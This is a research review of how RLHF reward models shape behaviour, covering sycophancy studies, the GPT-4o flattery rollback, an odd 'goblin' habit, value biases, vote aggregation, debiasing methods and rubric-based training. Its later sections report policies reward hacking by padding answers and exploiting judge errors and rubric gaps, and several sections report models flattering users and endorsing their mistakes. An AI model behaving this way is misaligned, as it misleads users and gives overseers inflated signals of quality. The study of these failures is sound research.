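Agreement is harder to study than length or formatting, because whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare the two responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy or matching the user's beliefs, GPT-4 marked which response showed more of it. The team then predicted people's choices with

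P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where each φ is +1 if A shows more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the feature's weight.

This small model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Movva and colleagues' 32 features fell much further short of a reward model on HH-RLHF. The two studies used different measures and different parts of the dataset, but the small model probably came closer partly because judgments such as "matches the user's beliefs" take the prompt into account, which the 32 features did not.

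Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors that a response would be chosen. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. With other features held equal, no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People's choices therefore favor both agreement and truth, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

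To examine that conflict, the team collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then used the reward model from Anthropic's Claude 2 training to score three kinds of response: a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing response that agreed with the mistake.

The reward model scored the sycophantic response above the brief correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic response, but for the most difficult misconceptions it scored the sycophantic one higher 45% of the time. This difference between the two corrections suggests that much of the 95% reflects the brief correction's lack of detail rather than a preference for agreement. The sycophantic responses had another advantage because the team had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts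 according to a similar reward model.

Crowd workers who could not look anything up compared the explained corrections with the sycophantic responses. They mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they chose wrong, a well-written falsehood had persuaded them, much like the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Flattery can't explain these errors, because the workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

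### Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model

If a reward model favours agreement on balance, optimising against it should make an assistant more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues measured three behaviours and found mixed results. Feedback sycophancy means praising an argument more when the user says they like it. Answer sycophancy means changing an answer to fit the user's stated belief. Mimicry means repeating a user's mistake, in this case attributing a famous poem to the wrong poet.

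Best-of-n selection with the Claude 2 reward model, using up to 32 responses, reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. But mimicry and feedback sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The two experiments used different prompts and starting models, and the paper doesn't establish which difference mattered.

The team also added a short exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. The same reward model then selected responses that were less sycophantic than those it selected without the exchange. The model could evidently distinguish sycophantic responses from truthful ones to some extent, but its ordinary scores did not fully reflect that ability.

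Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model cannot be its only source. But sycophancy remained after training, which suggests that the reward model did not strongly penalise it.

### Newer reward models and users' wrong answers

Fein and colleagues tested whether newer reward models still reward agreeing with a user's mistake. They kept only multiple-choice questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest. They then added a line in which the user suggests an answer, and scored the options again.

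| Reward model | Chooses the user's answer when it is wrong | Chooses the user's answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |

Ideally, the middle column would be 0% and the last column 100%. Even the best model abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one on about a quarter of the questions. Of the four newer models, AllenAI's was the most likely to follow the user, whether the user was right or wrong, which probably explains both its near-perfect result in the last column and its poor result in the middle one. The rate at which it followed wrong suggestions ranged from 27% on general-knowledge questions to 76% on school mathematics.

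Some switches are not signs of sycophancy. The reward models had answered all these questions correctly without a suggestion, yet four of the five switched away from at least 4% of their correct choices when the user suggested the right answer. Any change to the prompt seems to change some scores. This could also explain part of the figures in the middle column, particularly for DeBERTa, which behaved much the same whether the user was right or wrong.

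### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

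OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

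A made-up example shows how a new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose the main signal scores an honest response 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.0 higher. If the total reward is

main signal + w × thumbs signal,

the honest response wins as long as the weight w is below 0.5, and the flattering one wins above it. A developer who raised w from 0.4 to 0.6 would see a small adjustment on paper and a reversal in behaviour.

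Thumbs data also differ from preference pairs in ways that could favour flattery. Users are rating responses that flatter them, whereas the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study had no stake in the belief being discussed. Users also see only one response, without a more honest alternative to compare it with. Still, OpenAI notes that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

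OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its automatic evaluations of behaviour looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if its fault was pleasing them too much. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and trial results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

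The account is valuable because it concerns a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be. OpenAI changed several things together, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and did not publish a version trained without the thumbs signal. The company wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

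### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced another habit more precisely to a particular reward. It reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often.

The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

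Investigators then compared outputs for the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with these words higher. The reward was supposed to recognise a playful style, but creature metaphors were an easy way to score as playful. OpenAI does not explain how it built this reward, so the case may not involve human votes, but the mechanism resembles the one that favours lists or jargon.

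The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply. Mentions in those responses rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI then used some of the models' outputs for further fine-tuning, and these mentioned the creatures too, so later models learned the habit by imitation. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

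## Values, context and disagreement between people

A reward model that represents human values with nuance would weigh the same consideration differently depending on context. For example, it would favor a response that explains risks when a patient is deciding about surgery, but not when someone wants a pancake recipe. It would also represent disagreement by distinguishing a response that most people like and some hate from one that everybody mildly likes.

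A standard reward model takes the prompt as input, so in principle it can adjust its scores to context. Disagreement between people is harder to handle because the model gives each response a single score, regardless of who is asking.

### When a topic doesn't belong in the answer

In Community Alignment, responses that stress environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 percentage points lower, and the two responses differ in this respect in 13% of pairs. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the topic was irrelevant to what the users had asked. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the chosen response suggested a black tuxedo, while the rejected one opened by putting sustainability first and recommended renting or thrift shopping. When a beginner wanted to build a website, the rejected response began with the environmental impact of being online. The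 annotators don't seem to be hostile to the environment, since 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

Values probably play some part too, because the size of the penalty varied with the annotators' country and politics.

The training data record only that these responses lost. If a 34-point difference means that they won 33% of their pairs and lost 67%, a reward model that used only this feature would score them 0.71 lower. If a user then asked how to cut the carbon footprint of a house renovation, a model that had learned to penalize sustainability would take 0.71 off the response that addresses the question, while one that had learned to penalize off-topic advice would not. Both rules fit the training data about equally well if nearly all the pairs resemble the one about the tuxedo.

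Movva and colleagues warn that this could happen but did not measure whether it does. Reward models usually detect whether a response matches the subject of its prompt, as an earlier section described, so the problem probably doesn't arise when someone asks explicitly about carbon. The risk is greater when the topic is relevant but the prompt doesn't mention it. For example, someone choosing a car for a long commute may want to know about emissions.

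### Ranking every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that may come from a penalty carried over in this way. They gave ten leading reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the response, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

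The highest-scoring answers are reasonable but differ between models. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

The lowest-scoring words are more troubling, because in both models they include words for minority groups. The Gemma model's other lowest scores went to violent crimes and slurs, and the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of computer code. In the Llama model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the whole vocabulary. A low score is understandable because the word is an odd answer to the question, but it ranked below tens of thousands of meaningless fragments. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses. A reward model could then learn to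 penalise the words themselves, even after a prompt unrelated to hostility.

The models did adjust to context in other respects. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. More common words tended to score higher, but after the team controlled for how positive each word was, this held for only two of the ten models on the "best thing" prompt and eight on the "worst thing" prompt.

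Movva and colleagues say it is unclear how far results about one-word answers extend to ordinary requests. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a reward model's moral judgments, which is a reason for caution. They used pairs of texts, only one of which describes morally acceptable behaviour. When every prompt asked the same general question, the 70-billion-parameter model INF-ORM scored the acceptable text higher in 39.4% of pairs, worse than guessing. When the prompt gave an explicit instruction, it did so in 99.6%.

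The model could evidently distinguish right from wrong in these examples, but its scores reflected the difference only when the prompt made it relevant. This is partly desirable, because a description of bad conduct isn't always a bad response. It also means that a reward model may score low on a moral test because of the test's wording.

### What one reward model learned from HH-RLHF

Developers choose training data to teach particular values, so it is useful to know whether those values reach the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two versions of a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One version had not trained on HH-RLHF and the other had. GPT-4 Turbo marked each of the dataset's responses for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were intended, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. The team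 then fitted

score = prompt effect + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … ,

where each t is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each β is the change in score that goes with the feature when the others stay the same.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where scores run from about −8.5 to 6.2, and lowered the coefficient for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model had therefore learned an intended value and relied less on eloquence, although eloquence still counted.

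The reward model's agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%. It still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. GPT-4 Turbo's marks for helpfulness and harmlessness did not favor either response in 73% of the dataset's pairs. In the remaining pairs, the marks agreed with the human label 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model agreed with it, but only 34% of the time when both disagreed with it.

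Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that ambiguous or noisy labels cause part of the mismatch. Some of those labels may be mistakes, and others may record the judgment of a person who saw harm or help where most people would not, but the labels alone can't show which are which. In the second case, both models' outputs would contradict a minority view.

Tone also had a small effect. The team had a language model rewrite the style of 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, and agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the rewrite made the rejected response more positive, the odds that the reward model would newly disagree with the label rose by 12%. The reward model has only 435 million parameters and belongs to the DeBERTa family, which did poorly in the tests of hedging and mathematics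 in earlier sections. Larger models may therefore follow the labels more closely.

### Values from the base model

Preference pairs about recipes and computer code provide little information about whether love matters more than freedom. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's preferences on such questions can come from the language model it was built from.

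Psychologists have sorted lists of words into two groups. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friends". On 27 versions of a prompt that asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The ten best-scoring words for the Gemma models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. On another 27 versions that asked for something bad, the pattern reversed. The Llama and Gemma language models showed both patterns in the probabilities they gave these words before any fine-tuning.

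The ten reward models differ in more than their base model, so the team trained new ones from a small Llama and a small Gemma model with identical data and settings. The gap in how far the two leaned towards communion was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on about 100,000 preference pairs or more mostly removed it. But reward models built on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close that gap.

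Another developer's reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, still differed after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The training included a term that preserves the original model's abilities, and this term may also have preserved the original model's leanings.

Both "love" and "freedom" are good answers, and nobody needs a reward model to choose between them. But a developer who picks a base model for its benchmark scores also picks which answer the reward model favors, and the annotators had no say in that choice.

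### A 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B and 40% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher than B. This gap preserves the split, because the sigmoid turns 0.41 back into 60%. But best-of-n sampling selects the response with the highest score, so between these two it always picks A, and the 40% never get the response they prefer.

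Reinforcement learning can be gentler, depending on the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Christian and colleagues' later paper gives the standard formula for the policy that this training approximates:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the policy used to write A and B equally often and β is 1, it will write A 60% of the time, which matches the vote. If β is 10, it will write A 98% of the time. Developers who push hard for a higher score therefore turn a modest majority into near-unanimity.

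The score difference also doesn't depend on what caused the split. It would be 0.41 whether people have firm but opposite tastes, everyone is torn, or 40% of the annotators made a mistake.

### Pooled votes and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the person's income or the instructions they received. They proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. With more than two responses, this rule can put the majority's favourite in second place.

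Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Although 60% of people like A best, B has the higher Borda count, and fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes puts B about 0.3 ahead of A. Without C, A would lead by 0.41, so a response that nobody ranks first can change which of the other two wins. People in the majority could also restore A's lead by pretending to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

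B is arguably a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The more serious problem, as with clarifying questions, is that the votes don't record how much each person cares. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a chatbot helps students with university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from a mention of the grant and 20% gain 10, the mention is worth 1.2 points per user on average. But 80% of the votes go against it, so the training loss is lowest when the response that mentions the grant scores 1.39 lower than the one that doesn't.

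Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always correctly rank answers by their average benefit using comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer would need other information, such as ratings of how much each answer helped. But giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme views outweigh everyone else.

The proof about the Borda count assumes unlimited votes, an equal number of comparisons for every pair of responses, and a model that can assign any scores. Most real datasets have only a few comparisons per prompt, so a reward model trained on them matches the Borda count only roughly.

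### Where annotators differ

To find out which features people disagree about, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator in Community Alignment a separate weight for each feature. They assumed each feature's weights follow a bell curve and estimated its average and spread.

Annotators disagreed most about formatting. The average weight for using paragraphs instead of lists was −0.37, with a spread of 0.42, nearly twice the spread of any other feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Age, education and gender all predicted part of the difference. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would favour lists for everyone.

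Annotators' preference for responses that stressed sustainability averaged −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Assuming the same bell curve, about 10% of annotators favoured such responses. Political views were associated with differences in preferences about sustainability and cultural or spiritual reflections, but did not significantly predict whether people liked lists.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examines which groups' opinions trained reward models resemble. Seven models scored every possible answer to 493 questions from US opinion surveys. The study converted these scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups, defined by characteristics such as age, income and religion. Ranking the groups by how closely they matched each model gave fairly similar results across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People from the American South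 and people with less formal education were among the best matched, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes were among the worst.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the reward models' scores reflect Southern opinions. A model whose scores barely differ between the answers would spread its percentages almost evenly, so it would match any group whose members are evenly divided. That could produce a similar ranking of groups in every model. The models are also old, mostly from 2023.

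### What people share, and errors that averaging removes

Annotators largely agree on some preferences. In Community Alignment, the weight for direct, practical suggestions had an average of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A bell curve with these values implies that about 96% of annotators favoured such suggestions, so a single score represents this preference quite well.

Reward models have also learned many widely shared norms. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested this with short stories in which a person can reach a goal in an acceptable or unacceptable way, without stating the norm in the prompt. Five leading reward models scored the acceptable action higher in 88–95% of pairs. Across 24 models, scores on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on such tests of safety and morality.

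The leading reward models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favour those about gender and occupation. These tendencies partly cancel out, so an overall bias score can be close to zero. Models that scored higher on RewardBench avoided racial stereotypes more, but did not avoid gender stereotypes more.

Pooling votes can also make a reward model more reliable than the people who trained it. Suppose A gives the right dose of a medicine and B the wrong one, and 40% of annotators overlook the error and choose B. The votes split 60–40, as before, but everyone would want A to win every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if each judgment is a response's average value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the reward model ranks responses by that average.

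Shallow cues violate that condition. If annotators tend to overrate confident answers, their errors all go in the same direction, and adding votes makes the mistake more certain. Real differences in taste can also violate it, as the Pell Grant example shows.

### Scores that allow for disagreement

A reward model can return a range of scores in place of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional models do this. In one version, the model gives each response an average μ and a spread σ, and training fits

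P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ turns a number into a probability, much as the sigmoid does. Suppose A has an average of 1 and a spread of 2, and B has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1. The formula predicts a 60–40 split in favour of A. But A's score falls below −3.7 for the least favourable 1% of contexts, while B's stays near 0.3 even there. A cautious developer could choose B.

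The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The combined data have no label showing which instruction applied. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The table includes a second distributional version, which can represent several separate clusters of opinion.

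| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, judged by average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, judged by lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging responses by the lowest 1% of the distributional model's predicted scores led to roughly half as many failures as the standard model, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The gain came from this cautious rule, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one when responses were judged by their average score. The model's results also showed that something was missing from the data. The responses themselves explained 0.41 of the variation in value for the combined labels, compared with 0.63 for helpfulness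 alone and 0.53 for harmlessness alone. But the conflict here was between two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would separate groups of people with different values.

A distribution can show that a response is divisive but not who would like it. To predict that, the reward model needs information about the user. Elle found that adding a description such as the user's sex or age to the prompt barely changed how well the models matched the group described. In most cases, the match was better without it.

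Examples of a person's choices seem to work better than a label, at least when the model has learned to use them. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained reward models with 3 and 4 billion parameters to read up to 16 preference pairs before scoring a new pair. Each model returns a score and a measure of confidence for each response, and the training loss discourages strong conclusions from little evidence. In one setting, the loss is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a probability of 67% after one example and 94% after sixteen.

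Accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8% with more examples. Hong and colleagues also mixed examples from opposite sides of moral dilemmas. The model's choices followed the proportions of the mixture more closely than did the choices of a language model that writes out its judgments. The method assumes that the examples share one criterion, but a real user's choices may not.

A reward model that adapts to each user could also learn to tell people what they want to hear. Movva and colleagues therefore personalised only the preference for paragraphs or lists and kept all other weights the same for everyone. With 16 conversations per annotator, this raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from a single feature. Restricting personalisation in this way lets people who dislike bullet points avoid them without also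 filtering the political content of their answers.

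## Attempts to make reward models rely less on shallow cues

Reward models learn shallow cues because the cues predict people's choices in the training data. The most direct fix is to change the data, as Movva and colleagues did when they swapped the labels on some refusals. Developers can also edit a trained reward model's activations, or replace its single number with a written judgment. Most of these fixes have reduced some measured bias, but it is harder to tell whether a policy trained with the fixed reward model gets better or only learns to exploit a different cue.

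### Adding pairs in which the cue loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the four reward models from their study of length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To reduce the models' preference for jargon, for example, they looked for training pairs in which neither response contained any. GPT-4o added jargon to the rejected response, and the team paired this new version, still labeled as rejected, with the original chosen response. They also mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data varied.

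After this training, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the version with the added feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average scores on the original RewardBench barely changed.

Vagueness and jargon account for nearly all of the improvement. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before retraining, the models had preferred structured responses about as often as people did, and agreeable ones slightly less often, so they had no excess preference to correct. The new pairs taught them to reject lists and agreement without showing them when people want either. The smaller changes are uncertain because the test has only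 100 pairs per feature.

The rewritten response in each new pair was already the worse one before the changes. A reward model can often rank such a pair correctly from that response's other faults, without learning anything about jargon.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, separate length from content more strictly. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. Their method rewrites each response to match the other's length while trying to keep its meaning. If the preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons with these rewrites, the method attributes the original preference to length. It then adds a training pair in which B is labeled as better than the shortened A. It also adds pairs of equal length in which one response has worse content, so the model can't use length to choose between them.

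The team reports less length bias and more concise policies. However, some of the new labels depend on the reward model's own reversals. A model that could judge only length would choose almost arbitrarily between responses of equal length, so many of those labels would be wrong.

### Curating millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes an attempt to improve a whole dataset instead of targeting one cue. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people carefully checked a small set of pairs, and language models labeled a larger set. The team trained a reward model on the larger set and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it got right with probability p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so p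 = 0.9 led to one retrieved pair. Language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

For the remaining millions of pairs, the team used the reward model to choose which ones to relabel. They kept a pair as it was if the model confidently predicted its existing label.

A new Skywork model with 3 billion parameters scored 81.1 on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive length or formatting. An earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, also built on Llama, scored 64.7. Changes to the loss function had achieved much less. When an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model was trained with modified losses, no variant beat the original on average.

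Curation did not remove every cue. As earlier sections described, the new models still prefer direct wrong answers to hedged ones, and they sometimes give a correct solution a lower score for being long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Wang and colleagues of the 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama. The auditors rewrote responses to add one attribute at a time without changing their length. Of 17 attributes, the reward model favored 10 that a strong language model disfavored, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official.

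The second-stage filter may fail to remove such cues. If a reward model has already learned to favor headings, it will assign high confidence to pairs in which the response with headings won, and the filter will keep those pairs.

### Subtracting a direction from the activations

Retraining is expensive, and a developer may want to correct a reward model that already exists. Fein and colleagues edit the activations just before the model computes its score. To find the direction for hedging, they run the model on direct and hedged versions of the same answers. They subtract the average activations for direct answers from the average for hedged ones and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p. For any response with activations h, they then replace h with

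h − (p · h)p.

As with the reward direction earlier, p · h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction. Multiplying this number by p gives the part of h in that direction, and the subtraction removes only this part.

Suppose each unit in the hedging direction lowers the score by 0.5. If a hedged answer measures 2 in this direction and the direct version measures −1, the direction changes their scores by −1.0 and +0.5, which gives the direct answer a lead of 1.5. After the subtraction, both answers measure 0, which removes the lead along with any useful information in the same direction.

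The method worked for hedging in all five reward models. After the correction, a model still scored a direct answer higher than a hedged one if it had ranked the direct answers correctly, but now scored the hedged one higher if it had ranked them wrongly.

The team built the length direction from short and long correct solutions to mathematics problems. In DeBERTa, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the Skywork model built on Llama, which had scored long solutions too low, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The method also reduced three of the five models' preference for answers in particular positions in a list of options.

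Fein and colleagues could not reduce sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with users who are wrong, without also reducing the reward for agreeing with users who are right or causing other problems. A reward model seems to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same direction, so subtracting that direction weakens both. The team also classes sensitivity to particular models' writing styles as hard to correct, because style is entangled with content and can affect the score in several ways.

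The strength of the correction also matters. For stated confidence, the team multiplied the subtracted part by a factor and repeated the earlier test with the words "low", "medium" and "high". The table shows the rank correlations between preferred confidence and correctness.

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
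| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full strength doubled the correlation for one Skywork model and cut it by more than half for another. At one and a half times full strength, all five correlations were close to zero.

General accuracy fell only slightly, if at all. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the corrections for length and position, and did not change with the one for hedging. Best-of-n selection also improved only modestly. With 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Lamparth and colleagues' results for individual models show that all of this gain came from DeBERTa, while the four newer models changed by at most 0.2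 points.

### Judges that reason before they choose

A generative reward model writes out its judgment, so it could in principle detect that a long answer is mostly padding. On fixed pairs, this does not give it a clear advantage over a well-trained scalar model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that the best reasoning judge in its RM-Bench comparison, with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.9, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3 scored 82.6.

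Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges by using them to train a policy to write stories. In place of human readers, they used a 32-billion-parameter reference model that was fitted to Reddit votes and matched 79% of held-out ones. They trained smaller judges on its labels. Some judges reasoned before choosing between two stories, and others gave only their choice. The policy then repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt and learned from the judge's choice.

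The judges that reasoned first were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on fixed pairs of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge had the higher peak rating from the reference model. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, which usually corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Further training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the policy trained with the more accurate version was worse.

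The answer-only judges did not get rid of shallow cues either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint had the same opening line. The reference model still rated the policy highly, so it evidently did not penalize the repeated opening much.

The ranking of the two kinds of judge is uncertain. The reference model is an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the other answer-only judges. When a different model compared the stories, it chose the one from the answer-only side in only 42 of 80 cases. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference between them.

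### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where each s is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for mentioning stomach problems and 2 for explaining when to see a doctor. An accurate answer that leaves out the doctor gets 0.8. A longer one that covers all three points and adds two false claims gets 1.0, because no criterion mentions false claims.

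The judge can also make mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, biases and random noise. The biases include verbosity and self-certification, in which a response vouches for its own quality, like the "correct code" comment in an earlier section. Training can raise the reward by increasing the part of the score that comes from these biases.

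*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the results. Whenever the policy gained credit for a new criterion, the researchers recorded whether all three rejected that credit.

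With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credit that the checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Both judges made similar mistakes, giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely covered the right topic.

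The second problem remained with a stronger judge. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the policy was still preferred to the original model by judges that used the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, and most of the gains came from criteria that reward a response for mentioning something. The policy could therefore raise its reward by adding more claims. It exploited what the rubric left out, whereas the policy trained with the weak judge had mainly exploited that judge's mistakes.

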